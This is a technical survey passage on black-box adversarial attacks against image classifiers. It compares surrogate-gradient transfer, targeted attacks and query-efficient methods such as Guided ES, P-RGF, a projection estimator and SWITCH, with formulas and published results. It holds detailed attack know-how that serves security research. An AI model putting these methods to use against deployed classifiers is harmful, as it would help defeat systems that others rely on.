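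This doesn't establish that gradients disagree more across the two families, because the transformers might simply be harder to fool. Using a transformer as the surrogate helps to check. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the basic momentum attack from Visformer-S fooled five other transformers 26% of the time on average and four undefended convolutional networks 28% of the time. If the families were strictly divided, the attack should have worked clearly better on the other transformers. Gao and colleagues do report a notable drop when attacks move from transformers to convolutional targets, and Visformer-S is an imperfect test because it contains convolutions itself. Even so, ViT-B/16 was the hardest undefended target for this attack, and a plain vision transformer was also the hardest undefended target for MI-FGSM in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Some of the apparent disagreement between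 families is probably due to the robustness of plain vision transformers.

Similar architectures don't guarantee good transfer either. Liu and colleagues found that images made on VGG-16 with an iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than images made on ResNet-152 (82%) or ResNet-101 (79%). The test used 100 images, so these differences are too small to rank the surrogates, but they don't suggest that a shared design helps. Knowing the target's family is therefore less useful to an attacker than one might expect.

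### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify perturbed images correctly. This usually makes the model harder to attack, but it can also make it a better surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* generated adversarial examples on standard and adversarially trained versions of four architectures, then tested them on both versions of eight architectures. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on these examples, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

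| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Comparisons within a column are the most informative because the targets stay the same. Switching to a robust surrogate cut accuracy by 35 percentage points for adversarially trained targets, but by only 6 for standard ones. The paper suggests that adversarial training gives different models similar robust features and therefore a shared weakness, which would explain why the effect is much larger when both models are robust. A smoother surrogate gradient may also help, but smoothness alone doesn't obviously explain the difference between the columns.

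The experiment used an attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. It didn't compare the angles of the raw gradients. The result is a good reason to include an adversarially trained surrogate in a hybrid attack, particularly if the target might be robust, but it doesn't show how many queries this would save.

### Targeted attacks

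An untargeted attack only has to move away from the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how much freedom this leaves:

$$\nabla\left(-\log p_y\right) = \sum_{c\neq y} p_c\left(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_y\right).$$

Each term of the gradient in an untargeted attack lowers the score of the correct class y and raises the score of one wrong class c, weighted by the probability that the model gives to c. All the terms lower y, so if two models agree on which changes make an image look less like a dog, the surrogate gradient can help even if they disagree about which wrong class is most likely. In a targeted attack, the gradient on an unaltered image is close to ∇z_t − ∇z_y, where t is the chosen class. If t is "teapot", the models also have to agree on which changes make the image look more like a teapot.

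Transfer rates fall sharply when the target model must output a label the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues chose target classes far in meaning from the correct ones and found that examples made on a single network almost never transferred with the chosen label. When the researchers attacked several surrogates at once, a large share of the examples did transfer with that label.

Poorer alignment explains only part of the drop. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, average alignment was about 20% lower for targeted than for untargeted attacks, far too small a difference to turn frequent success into near-total failure. Targeted attacks also face a much stricter test of success. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can end in any of 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack must reach one specific class, often after a longer path on which errors can accumulate. Researchers currently allow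 for this by giving targeted attacks more iterations. Wang and colleagues use 300, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks.

### Why agreement falls during an attack

All the causes so far apply even to an unaltered image, so they don't by themselves explain why the surrogate's gradient became less aligned with the target's over the iterations when Cheng and colleagues attacked Inception-v3. Their method also gave the surrogate less weight over the iterations. It calculates that weight from a query-based estimate of alignment, whereas the measured alignment uses the target's true gradient. The two declines therefore suggest that an attacker can detect the loss of agreement without access to that gradient. The gradient estimate that combined the surrogate with queries stayed better aligned than the surrogate alone.

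They measured the fall but did not test what causes it. One candidate is curvature. After a step of length η along v, the target's slope in that same direction is approximately

$$\alpha\,\lVert g\rVert_2 + \eta\,\kappa.$$

In the earlier example with α = 0.1, ‖g‖ = 2 and κ = −3, a step of 0.1 changes the slope from 0.2 to −0.1. The attacker then computes a new surrogate gradient, but it will suit the new position only if the surrogate's surface curves in a similar way to the target's. Two models with roughly similar slopes may differ more in how those slopes change.

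The gradients may also disagree because the surrogate comes to favour a different wrong class from the target. As an attack on an image of a dog proceeds, the surrogate may assign a high probability to wolf while the target's output shifts towards fox. By the cross-entropy formula, the surrogate's gradient then consists almost entirely of the wolf term, so an untargeted attack starts to resemble a targeted attack towards wolf, which the target's own gradient doesn't favour. The altered images also move away from the photographs that both models were trained on, into regions where neither model has been fitted to correct labels. Biggio and colleagues raised a similar concern about regions with little training data.

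Some of the decline could also come from the averaging. If the later averages leave out images on which the attack has already succeeded, the remaining images are harder, and the surrogate may have been poorly aligned on them from the start. Averaging over the same images throughout would remove this effect. Measuring alignment after random changes of the same size as the attack's would show whether distance from the original image alone is enough to reduce alignment.

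### Does alignment predict transfer at all?

The clearest evidence that gradient alignment can affect transfer comes from *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which reports an experiment on 16 pairs of LeNet models, small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. Half the pairs were trained to have parallel input gradients, and the other half to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that training a model's gradients to be nearly perpendicular to a reference model's makes it significantly more robust to transferred attacks. Such training could also change other properties of the models, but those changes seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 92%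 and 17%.

A small study, *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026), found no significant correlation between two different models' average gradient alignment at unaltered points and the damage done by attacks transferred between them (Spearman correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). The models label grid measurements as normal or as a cyberattack, and damage is the drop in macro-F1, a score that counts both classes equally. From a conventional neural network to a simulated quantum classifier, alignment was 0.398 and damage was 0.268. In the opposite direction, alignment was similar, at 0.364, but damage was only 0.058.

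Islam and Shihavuddin attribute this to a badly fitted surrogate. About 71% of the data were attacks, and they had trained the conventional network without correcting for the imbalance. It labelled 96.6% of rows as attacks and scored slightly worse than random guessing, so there were few correct predictions for a perturbation to change. After they refitted it with balanced weights, the damage was similar in both directions (0.211 and 0.242). On their account, there was no real asymmetry for alignment to predict. The explanation is convincing for that pair of models, and repeating the correlation with the refitted network would test whether it holds for the rest.

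The null result is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.20 with a p-value of 0.70 implies about six pairs of models, and with so few pairs the correlation would have to reach nearly 0.9 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The inputs also had only eight dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.35 in magnitude, so an alignment of 0.398 is much less informative than an alignment of 0.1 on a photograph. All the detectors were weak too, scoring between 0.47 and 0.63 before any attack, where random guessing gives 0.50.

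In the same study, gradient alignment with two of the targets, both kernel-based classifiers, was no better than random, but transferred attacks still damaged them. For one of the two, moving every input by the same random displacement reproduced 83% of the damage. A model that fragile will appear vulnerable to transfer whatever the surrogate's gradient is, so a transfer rate is weak evidence of alignment unless random noise of the same size does clearly less harm.

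## How much weight should the search give the surrogate gradient?

An attacker who can use both a surrogate gradient and a limited number of queries must decide how much to rely on each. The best balance depends on the alignment α, which the attacker doesn't know and which tends to fall as the attack goes on. The simplest approach is to fix a weight in advance, though it will sometimes be wrong. Using a few queries to estimate α usually works better, and one method needs no weight at all.

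### Stretching the search

*Guided evolutionary strategies* (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2019) changes only how an ordinary random search samples directions. The search is a form of evolution strategy, which minimises a function f without using its gradient. It draws a random change ε, evaluates f at x + ε and x − ε, where x is the current point, and uses the difference to estimate the slope along ε. Normally it draws ε from a distribution that favours no direction. Guided ES stretches this distribution along recent surrogate gradients, so that more of the samples lie close to them.

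The method keeps the last k surrogate gradients and computes U, a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace. It then draws ε from a normal distribution with covariance σ²Σ, where

$$\Sigma = \frac{1-w}{D}\,I + \frac{w}{k}\,UU^{\top}.$$

Here w is the share of the variance reserved for the surrogate subspace. The rest spreads evenly over all D dimensions. (The paper writes α for 1 − w, which would clash with alignment.) At w = 0 the search ignores the surrogate, and at w = 1 it looks only along surrogate gradients. One pair of evaluations gives the estimate

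$$\hat g = \frac{\beta}{2\sigma^2}\,\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x-\varepsilon)\bigr]\,\varepsilon,$$

where β sets the overall scale.

Even a surrogate gradient that points the wrong way cannot send this search uphill on average. Curvature affects both evaluations equally and cancels in the difference, so up to second order the estimate is (β/σ²)(εᵀg)ε, which averages to βΣg. Its dot product with the true gradient is

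$$\beta\, g^{\top}\Sigma\, g = \beta\,\lVert g\rVert_2^2\left(\frac{1-w}{D} + \frac{w}{k}\lVert\rho\rVert_2^2\right) \ge 0.$$

Here ‖ρ‖ is the alignment between the true gradient and the whole surrogate subspace, which is |α| when k = 1. The search steps along −ĝ, so the expected step is either downhill or zero. An attack maximises its objective, so it steps along +ĝ instead, and the expected step is either uphill or zero. Reversing a surrogate gradient makes no difference, because UUᵀ stays the same when a column of U changes sign. The surrogate only affects where the search probes, and the search uses the slopes it measures there to choose which way to move.

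*Boiling Down Uncertainty* (2026) divides the work in the same way to generate scenarios for planning under uncertainty, and proves a descent guarantee for any choice of subspace. Such guarantees cover only the direction of a step, so a step that is too long can still overshoot.

Choosing w is a trade-off. A larger w makes the estimate less noisy, because the probes cover fewer dimensions, but it also pulls the estimate towards the surrogate subspace. Maheswaranathan and colleagues minimised the expected squared error over w and β for a single pair of probes. They found that the best weight is almost all or nothing:

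- If ‖ρ‖ is below √(k/D), the search should ignore the surrogate (w = 0).
- If ‖ρ‖ is above √((k+4)/(D+4)), it should look only in the surrogate subspace (w = 1).
- In the narrow band between these values, a mixture is best.

For a CIFAR image and one surrogate gradient, the thresholds are 0.018 and 0.040. Ma and colleagues reported average alignments from 0.085 to 0.235 for their eight surrogates, all above both thresholds, so the rule would put all the weight on the surrogate. With ten past gradients in the subspace, the thresholds rise to 0.057 and 0.067, so adding old gradients helps only if they increase the alignment enough. These thresholds apply to an attacker who makes only two evaluations per step. An attacker who can make more should rely on the surrogate less.

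The thresholds are of little direct use when ‖ρ‖ is unknown. Maheswaranathan and colleagues left estimating it during the search to future work and used w = ½ and β = 2 in all their experiments. In one, they minimised random quadratic functions and deliberately added a bias to the gradient. Guided ES descended quickly while the biased gradient was useful, then behaved like a random search. They did not test Guided ES on adversarial attacks.

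*Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle* (2019) also reports that one half worked best when tuning Guided ES for its experiments. However, the covariance formula printed there omits the divisions by D and k. With one surrogate direction and a setting of one half, the printed formula makes the variance along that direction only twice the variance along any other, while the original formula makes it D + 1 times as large. If the experiments followed the printed formula, their result is little evidence for using one half in the original.

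### Measuring the alignment first

P-RGF, Cheng and colleagues' prior-guided version of RGF for black-box attacks, estimates the alignment during the attack. It works in the score-based setting, and one iteration goes as follows.

1. Compute the surrogate gradient at the current image and scale it to unit length to get v.
2. Query the target at x and at x + σv. The finite difference gives vᵀg, the slope along v. If it is negative, replace v with −v.
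3. Every tenth iteration, estimate ‖g‖ by measuring the slope along S = 10 random unit directions w₁, …, w_S.
4. Divide vᵀg by ‖g‖ to get α, and compute from it the best weight λ\*.
5. If λ\* = 1, use v as the gradient estimate without further queries. Otherwise draw q random directions biased towards v, measure the slope along each, and average them as in ordinary RGF.
6. Take a projected gradient step along the estimate.

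The third step works because finding the length of a gradient is much easier than finding its direction. A random unit direction captures 1/D of the gradient's squared length on average, so multiplying the average squared slope by D gives an estimate of the whole:

$$\lVert g\rVert_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(w_s^{\top} g\right)^2}.$$

The typical error with ten probes is about 22% if the finite differences are accurate. Cheng and colleagues found this error acceptable, and the norm changes slowly enough to reuse for ten iterations.

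The biased directions in the fifth step have the form

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\;r_i,$$

where r_i is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. A fraction λ of each direction's squared length therefore lies along v. Uniform sampling corresponds to λ = 1/D. Cheng and colleagues derived the estimate's expected squared error as a function of λ, allowing for the best rescaling, and found the λ that minimises it:

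$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{D+2q-2},\\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2 Dq-\alpha^4 D(D+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between},\\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{D+2q-2}. \end{cases}$$

The weight rises with α². If the surrogate is better than a random direction, the weight falls as q grows, because an attacker who can make more measurements needs the surrogate less.

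### A worked example

For a CIFAR image, D = 3,072, so with q = 50, D + 2q − 2 is 3,170. The lower cut-off is then √(1/3,170), or about 0.018, and the upper one is √(99/3,170), or about 0.177. If the surrogate's alignment is above 0.177, P-RGF follows the surrogate gradient alone. In untargeted attacks, the average alignments of Ma and colleagues' surrogates fall on both sides of this value.

For the weakest of them, at α = 0.108, the formula gives λ\* ≈ 0.016, which is about 48 times the uniform value of 1/D ≈ 0.0003 but still small. Each sampled direction is about 83 degrees from v, compared with about 89 degrees for a typical random one. This small tilt toward v matters because all 50 directions share it, while their random parts point different ways and partly cancel. In the final estimate, v accounts for about 23% of the squared length.

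With uniform sampling, 50 directions capture 1.6% of the true gradient's squared length. The surrogate alone captures 1.2%, and P-RGF with λ\* captures 1.9%. Setting λ = 0.5 gives only 1.2%, which is worse than ignoring the surrogate. At that weight, the part the sampled directions share dominates their average, so the 50 queries yield a direction almost parallel to v, which the attacker already had.

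The captured share is fairly flat near the optimum, so the 22% error in the norm does little harm here. Overestimating or underestimating α by a fifth changes λ\* to about 0.021 or 0.013, respectively, and either value reduces the captured share by less than 1% in relative terms.

### Why a negative alignment costs little

The formula for λ\* contains only α², so a surrogate with an alignment of −0.108 gets the same weight as one with +0.108. During sampling, the attack multiplies each direction by its measured slope. If v points downhill, a probe that tilts towards it tends to have a negative slope, which reverses the probe's contribution. The sign of α matters only when λ\* = 1 and the attack follows v without sampling. P-RGF already has the sign by then from the finite difference it measured in the second step to compute α, so correcting a reversed surrogate gradient takes no further queries.

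The correction accounts only for the slope at the current image. For Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues measured slopes over a distance of about 0.05 and then took steps of length 2, almost 40 times as long, so curvature can still make a step fail. Unlike the simple loop, projected gradient ascent keeps a failed step and continues from there.

### Results on ImageNet

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and undefended networks as the targets. The attacks were untargeted, used an ℓ2 budget of √(0.001·D), and could make at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries over successful attacks. A later section covers the tests on defended networks.

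| Method | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, no surrogate | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | 97.8%, 1,021 | 99.7%, 624 | 99.3%, 511 |
| P-RGF, λ\* | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Averaging, best weight | 97.9%, 735 | 99.7%, 320 | 99.5%, 250 |

With λ\*, the attack needed 43% fewer queries than RGF on Inception-v3 and 61% fewer on ResNet-50, and its success rates were almost the same. The larger reduction on ResNet-50 may be due to that model's similarity to the surrogate, though three targets are too few to tell.

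Fixed weights did much worse than adapted ones. Fixing λ at 0.5, roughly the default weight in Guided ES with one surrogate direction, saved only 15% of the queries on Inception-v3 and lowered the success rate. That saving is probably overstated, because the query averages leave out failed attacks. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the same weight reduced success on Inception-v3 from 94.4% to 85.4% and saved no queries (1,578 compared with 1,565). Adapting the weight brought the ℓ∞ attack down to 979 queries at 93.8% success. Cheng and colleagues did not run Guided ES itself, so this is evidence against a fixed weight of one half in this kind of attack, not a direct comparison of the two methods.

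The surrogate's benefit also depends on how good the random search already is. Changes that are smooth across an image tend to be more effective than pixel-by-pixel noise, so Cheng and colleagues also drew random directions on a coarse 50 × 50 grid and enlarged them to full size. This alone cut RGF to 910 queries on Inception-v3. Adding the surrogate with its best weight cut that to 649, a 29% reduction, compared with 43% without the coarse grid.

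### Accuracy per query

The weight λ\* gives the most accurate estimate for a fixed number of queries, but it doesn't necessarily give the fastest attack. When P-RGF follows the surrogate alone, an iteration takes about 3 queries: one at the current image, one for the slope along v, and one on average for the norm. When it samples, an iteration takes about 53. In the CIFAR example with α = 0.108, sampling raises the captured share from 1.2% to 1.9% but takes almost 18 times as many queries. If progress is proportional to squared alignment, as the guaranteed gain for a well-chosen step is, following the surrogate alone makes about ten times as much progress per query.

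This favours following the surrogate even when its alignment is well below P-RGF's cut-off of 0.177. However, if the surrogate repeats its errors from step to step, its alignment at one step overstates its value, and random measurements may be worth the queries they use.

The last row of the results table comes from an alternative that Cheng and colleagues describe in an appendix. It runs ordinary RGF, scales the result to unit length and averages it with v, weighting each roughly in proportion to its expected alignment with the true gradient. To save queries, it skips the random measurements when v's weight is above about 0.41. By the same formulas, that weight corresponds to an alignment of about 0.09 for CIFAR images and 0.010 for Inception-v3, half the cut-offs of P-RGF.

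The variant needed slightly fewer queries than P-RGF on all three targets (735 compared with 745 on Inception-v3), so P-RGF does not need its elaborate sampling distribution to work. Both methods do measure the alignment and stop sampling when the surrogate is good enough.

### Letting the measured slopes set the weight

P-RGF stops sampling at high alignment because of how it combines its measurements. The slope along a biased direction u_i is a single number that mixes contributions from v and the random part r_i, and averaging does not separate them. At high alignment, the contribution from v is so large that it obscures the information about r_i.

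Cheng, Wu and Zhu avoid the mixing by measuring v separately. Their estimator takes v and q random directions, makes them all perpendicular to one another, and measures the slope along each:

$$\hat g = (v^{\top} g)\,v + \sum_{i=1}^{q} (u_i^{\top} g)\,u_i.$$

This is the projection of the true gradient onto the subspace that the measured directions span. It has the highest squared alignment of any direction in that subspace. The attacker doesn't have to choose λ or estimate ‖g‖, because each direction's weight is the slope measured along it. A reversed surrogate gets a negative weight, and a useless one gets a weight near zero.

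The expected squared alignment, given earlier as α² + q(1 − α²)/(D − 1), follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The surrogate captures α² of the true gradient's squared length, and each random direction captures on average 1/(D − 1) of the rest. In the worst case, when α = 0, the total is q/(D − 1), slightly more than the q/D from q perpendicular random directions without a surrogate. A useless surrogate therefore doesn't make the estimate worse. It only adds one query per iteration, an increase of about 2% when q = 50.

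The next table gives the share of the true gradient's squared length that each method's estimate captures, calculated from the formulas for D = 3,072 and q = 50.

| Estimate | α = 0.05 | α = 0.108 | α = 0.235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling (RGF) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Surrogate alone | 0.3% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| P-RGF, λ\* | 1.7% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Projection | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.1% |

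Projection gives the best estimate in every column, and its lead over P-RGF with λ\* is largest when the surrogate is fairly well aligned. But it makes all 51 slope measurements at every step, even at α = 0.235, where P-RGF would follow the surrogate for about 3 queries and get most of the benefit. An attacker could combine the two methods by measuring the slope along v first and adding random directions only if that slope is too small.

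The projection can also include other directions, at one query each. Cheng, Wu and Zhu analyse the case where the extra direction is the previous step's estimate. Their only experiment on adversarial attacks used that estimate rather than a surrogate gradient, because they considered the benefit of surrogates in attacks already established. Adding the estimate reduced the median number of queries from 777 to 484 in targeted attacks on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and from 1,596 to 572 at half the learning rate. The previous estimate helps more when the steps are shorter because the gradient changes less between them.

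### What the guarantee assumes

The alignment formula follows from geometry alone and holds wherever the loss has a gradient, provided the measured slopes are exact. For a neural network, finite differences only approximate these slopes.

Cheng, Wu and Zhu's claim that the whole search converges at least as fast as RGF depends on much stronger assumptions: the function is convex and smooth, the search has no constraints, and a query returns the exact slope along any direction. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and an attack must stay within its perturbation budget. The step in their theory also shrinks when the measured slopes are small, whereas ordinary ℓ2 projected gradient ascent takes steps of a fixed length.

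For neural networks, then, the result supports using the estimator but doesn't prove that the attack will succeed or need fewer queries. Cheng, Wu and Zhu leave the non-convex case to future work, but they did test the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard non-convex problem, in 256 dimensions with a deliberately biased gradient as the guide. The guided search converged faster there too, which is encouraging, though the function's single curved valley is much simpler than an image classifier's loss surface.

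### Removing the bias

Ryabchenko, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization*, prove a guarantee that doesn't need convexity. They object that Guided ES and the projection estimator are biased because, on average, both overweight the surrogate direction relative to the rest of the gradient. This bias helps while the surrogate is good but can hinder the search later.

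Their method starts with a prediction m of the gradient and uses random probes to correct it:

$$\hat g = m + \left[\frac{f(x+\tau u)-f(x)}{\tau} - m^{\top}u\right]u.$$

The bracket is the difference between the slope measured along a random direction u and the slope that m predicts. If the prediction is perfect, the bracket is close to zero and the probe adds almost no noise. Otherwise, the corrections average out to the part of the gradient that m misses. Either way, the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of a very slightly smoothed version of f. To get m, the method measures the slope along the surrogate gradient, as the projection estimator does. It also estimates how much of the gradient is missing from m and takes longer steps when little is missing.

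For smooth functions with bounded gradients, the method approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. Its convergence rate lies between those of ordinary gradient descent and unguided random search, depending on how well the surrogate and true gradients align during the search. The method doesn't require knowing this alignment in advance, and its rate is within logarithmic factors of the rate achieved with the best step sizes. However, a point where the gradient vanishes may not be an adversarial example, and the theory doesn't account for a perturbation budget.

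In one experiment, Ryabchenko and colleagues searched for the initial motion of a fluid that would carry dye into a given shape, using a shorter simulation as the surrogate. The problem had 8,192 dimensions, and each method was allowed 16 evaluations per step. Guided ES improved quickly at first, then levelled off as alignment fell, while the unbiased method kept improving and reached the lowest final error. The default weight in Guided ES may explain this. With one surrogate direction and w = ½, the expected update weights that direction 8,193 times as heavily as any other, so a step size that is safe along the surrogate is far too short elsewhere. In a second experiment, on the shapes of molecules, the surrogate stayed useful throughout, and both methods beat unguided search.

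They didn't test any adversarial attacks, and their theory predicts little benefit from a surrogate at the alignments typical of image classifiers. The best step size in the theory is proportional to 1/(D(1 − α²)) until it reaches a fixed maximum. At an alignment of α = 0.108, it is only 1.2% larger than with no surrogate, and at α = 0.235 it is 5.8% larger. Doubling it would take an alignment of about 0.71, three times the highest average that Ma and colleagues reported. An unbiased estimate also has to recover the large part of the gradient that the surrogate misses, and the noise from doing so grows with D. An attack can ignore much of that part because it only needs to change the predicted class.

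## Does reversing the surrogate gradient work when following it fails?

P-RGF and the projection estimator use a tiny test step to find whether to follow or reverse the surrogate gradient, which uses a query without updating the image. SWITCH takes a full step instead, and if the target's loss falls, it tries the same step in the opposite direction, so every query tests an image that the attack might keep. But when both steps fail, the attacker has learned little about which other directions to try.

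Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) first described the attack in *Switching Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They later revised the algorithm, shortened most of the steps and added "Transferable" to the title. Comparing the two versions helps show what reversal contributes.

### One iteration of SWITCH

The attacker holds the current image x_t and knows the target's loss there, L_last. In the revised version, an iteration goes as follows.

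1. Compute the surrogate gradient at x_t and scale it to unit length to get v.
2. Query the target at x_t + ηv. If the loss has not fallen below L_last, keep this step.
3. Otherwise, query the target at x_t − ηv. If the loss there is above L_last, keep the reverse step.
4. If both steps lower the loss, take the one that lowers it less.
5. Record the loss at the new image as L_last, even if it is lower than before.

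An iteration takes one query if the forward step works and two if it doesn't. The first version moved to x_t − ηv after every failed forward step, without comparing the two losses. The comparison takes no extra query, because the attacker needs the target's loss at the new image anyway.

SWITCH-RGF, an extension in the revised version, differs from SWITCH only when both steps fail, in which case it uses about 50 queries to compute an RGF estimate and follows that instead.

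Both attacks use a fixed step size. Under the ℓ2 norm, the revised version uses steps of 0.1 and a budget of 1.0 for CIFAR images, and steps of 0.2 and a budget of 2.0 for TinyImageNet. In either case, ten steps in a straight line use up the whole budget.

### The argument for reversing

Ma and colleagues justify the reversal by treating the target's loss as linear over a step. The changes along v and −v are then equal and opposite, so if the forward step lowers the loss, the reverse step must raise it. As the second-order formula showed, this stops holding when the step is long enough for curvature to outweigh the slope.

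In the first version's measurements, reversing after a failed forward step raised the loss above its previous value only 44.3% to 53.3% of the time in untargeted attacks on three TinyImageNet models. The steps were very long, at 2.0 out of an ℓ2 budget of 4.6, or 0.01 out of an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the loss had been linear over the step, reversing after a failed step would have raised it every time.

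The same measurements help explain the other failures. After 25.9% to 30.5% of failed forward steps, the reverse step left the loss even lower than the forward step had. By the second-order formula, this means that v pointed uphill but the step was too long, so reversing was the wrong response. After another 21% to 25%, the reverse step lowered the loss less than the forward step had, which suggests that v pointed downhill and the step was again too long. The second-order formula is only a rough guide for steps this long, so these shares are estimates, but they suggest that about half of the failed steps should have been shorter.

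### How often does the reverse step succeed?

In the revised version, SWITCH reversed the surrogate gradient in 49.8% to 62.0% of iterations in untargeted attacks and 73.2% to 83.7% in targeted ones. The reversed step improved on the previous loss in 59.8% to 92.3% of the untargeted cases and 47.0% to 66.9% of the targeted ones. The untargeted success rates are higher than in the first version, as expected with shorter steps, although the budgets also changed.

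These figures, which put the surrogate gradient's error rate at half or more, probably overstate how often it is wrong, because an image that the attack never solves contributes far more iterations than one it solves quickly. In untargeted ℓ2 attacks on WRN-28, half of the images took 15 queries or fewer. The 2.7% that failed used all 10,000 queries each, about two thirds of the queries spent on the whole test set.

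A made-up example shows how much this can distort the rate. Suppose that 97 images take 20 iterations each and need a reversal in 20% of them, while another three images stall for 6,250 iterations each, with reversals in 60%. The rate over all iterations is 56%, although the surrogate gradient was right 80% of the time on nearly every image. According to the caption in the first version, the rates cover all iterations, and the revised rates probably do too. The query counts suggest that stalled images dominate these rates. Averaging each image's own reversal rate would show whether they do.

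Stalled images can also make reversal look more successful than it is. In the earlier example of an overlong step, with α = 0.1, ‖g‖ = 2, κ = −6 and η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.01 along v and by 0.05 along −v, so SWITCH takes the forward step because it lowers the loss less. If the curvature and the surrogate gradient stay the same, the slope along v at the new image is −0.4. Another step along v would lower the loss by 0.07, so SWITCH reverses, which raises the loss by 0.01 and returns the image to where it started.

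This round trip takes four queries, so an attack limited to 10,000 queries could repeat it 2,500 times. The forward step fails in every iteration, and the reverse step beats the previous loss in every second iteration, because SWITCH has lowered L_last in between. The loss never rises above its starting value. The targeted rates are not far from this pattern, but that alone doesn't prove the attacks were repeating this round trip.

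### Success with and without reversal

Ma and colleagues also ran the attack without reversal, following the surrogate gradient at every step regardless of how the target's loss changed. The next table gives the success rate and the average number of queries under the ℓ2 norm, counting each failed image as 10,000 queries. RGF uses no surrogate.

| Attack and target | No reversal | SWITCH | SWITCH-RGF | RGF |
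|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 untargeted, PyramidNet-272 | 39.8%, 6,077 | 90.0%, 1,442 | 100%, 555 | 100%, 1,173 |
| CIFAR-10 untargeted, WRN-28 | 80.5%, 1,982 | 97.3%, 407 | 99.4%, 695 | 99.4%, 1,672 |
| CIFAR-10 targeted, WRN-28 | 53.2%, 4,722 | 89.6%, 1,562 | 97.6%, 1,769 | 97.4%, 2,643 |
| TinyImageNet untargeted, DenseNet-121 | 25.6%, 7,542 | 98.6%, 311 | 99.4%, 1,064 | 99.4%, 1,536 |
| TinyImageNet targeted, DenseNet-121 | 4.3%, 9,608 | 74.7%, 3,457 | 83.0%, 4,593 | 87.5%, 4,512 |

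SWITCH succeeds far more often than the attack without reversal in every row. In untargeted attacks on WRN-28, it also averages fewer queries when each failure counts as 10,000 queries (407, compared with 1,982 without reversal). Its average over successful attacks alone is higher (139 queries, compared with 39), but these averages exclude failed images, and SWITCH solves many hard images that the attack without reversal never does.

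Reversal doesn't speed up the attack on easy images. With failures again included, the median on WRN-28 was 12 queries without reversal and 15 with it. The median also rose slightly on the other two CIFAR-10 targets where both medians were low, from 16 to 19 on GDAS and from 11 to 13 on WRN-40. On many images, the attacker can apparently ignore an occasional fall in the loss because later steps make up for it. Checking the reverse direction uses a query that could have gone to another forward step.

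The attack without reversal is also a weak baseline. It ignores the target's losses, so it amounts to a transfer attack that queries the target after each step to check whether it has succeeded. Such an attack can settle at the image that maximises the surrogate's loss within the perturbation budget, and the thousands of remaining queries then change nothing. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using any feedback from the target, or from anything that moves the image away from that point. An attack that reversed at random moments, or one that shortened the step after a failure, would be a better control.

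### Is the RGF fallback worth 50 queries?

The value of SWITCH-RGF's fallback to a gradient estimate depends on how often plain SWITCH fails. On PyramidNet-272, the fallback solves the 10% of images that plain SWITCH doesn't and cuts the average from 1,442 queries to 555. In the untargeted attack on DenseNet-121, plain SWITCH already solves 98.6% of images, and the fallback adds 0.8 percentage points while more than tripling the average number of queries and raising the median from 56 to 663. On most of those images, the attack would evidently have recovered after a few more steps that use few queries. SWITCH-RGF estimates the gradient the first time both the surrogate gradient and its reverse fail. Waiting for several such failures in a row might keep most of the benefit with fewer queries.

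In untargeted attacks on WRN-28, using the surrogate lets SWITCH-RGF match the success rate of RGF alone with 58% fewer queries. It also beats P-RGF with the same surrogate on this target (99.1% success at 1,182 queries). In the targeted attack on DenseNet-121, however, SWITCH-RGF succeeds slightly less often than RGF and needs slightly more queries. On the two ResNeXt-101 targets in the same experiment, its success rates are within half a percentage point of RGF's, and it needs only about 8% fewer queries.

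Plain SWITCH can still be the better choice if queries are scarce. In that targeted attack on DenseNet-121, it used a median of 983 queries, compared with 3,570 for RGF, although RGF eventually succeeded on more images.

### Why accept a step that lowers the loss?

If both steps fail and the attacker keeps the same image, the next iteration produces the same v and the same two failures, because the surrogate gradient depends only on the image. The attack is stuck until the attacker changes the direction, the step size or, as SWITCH does, the image.

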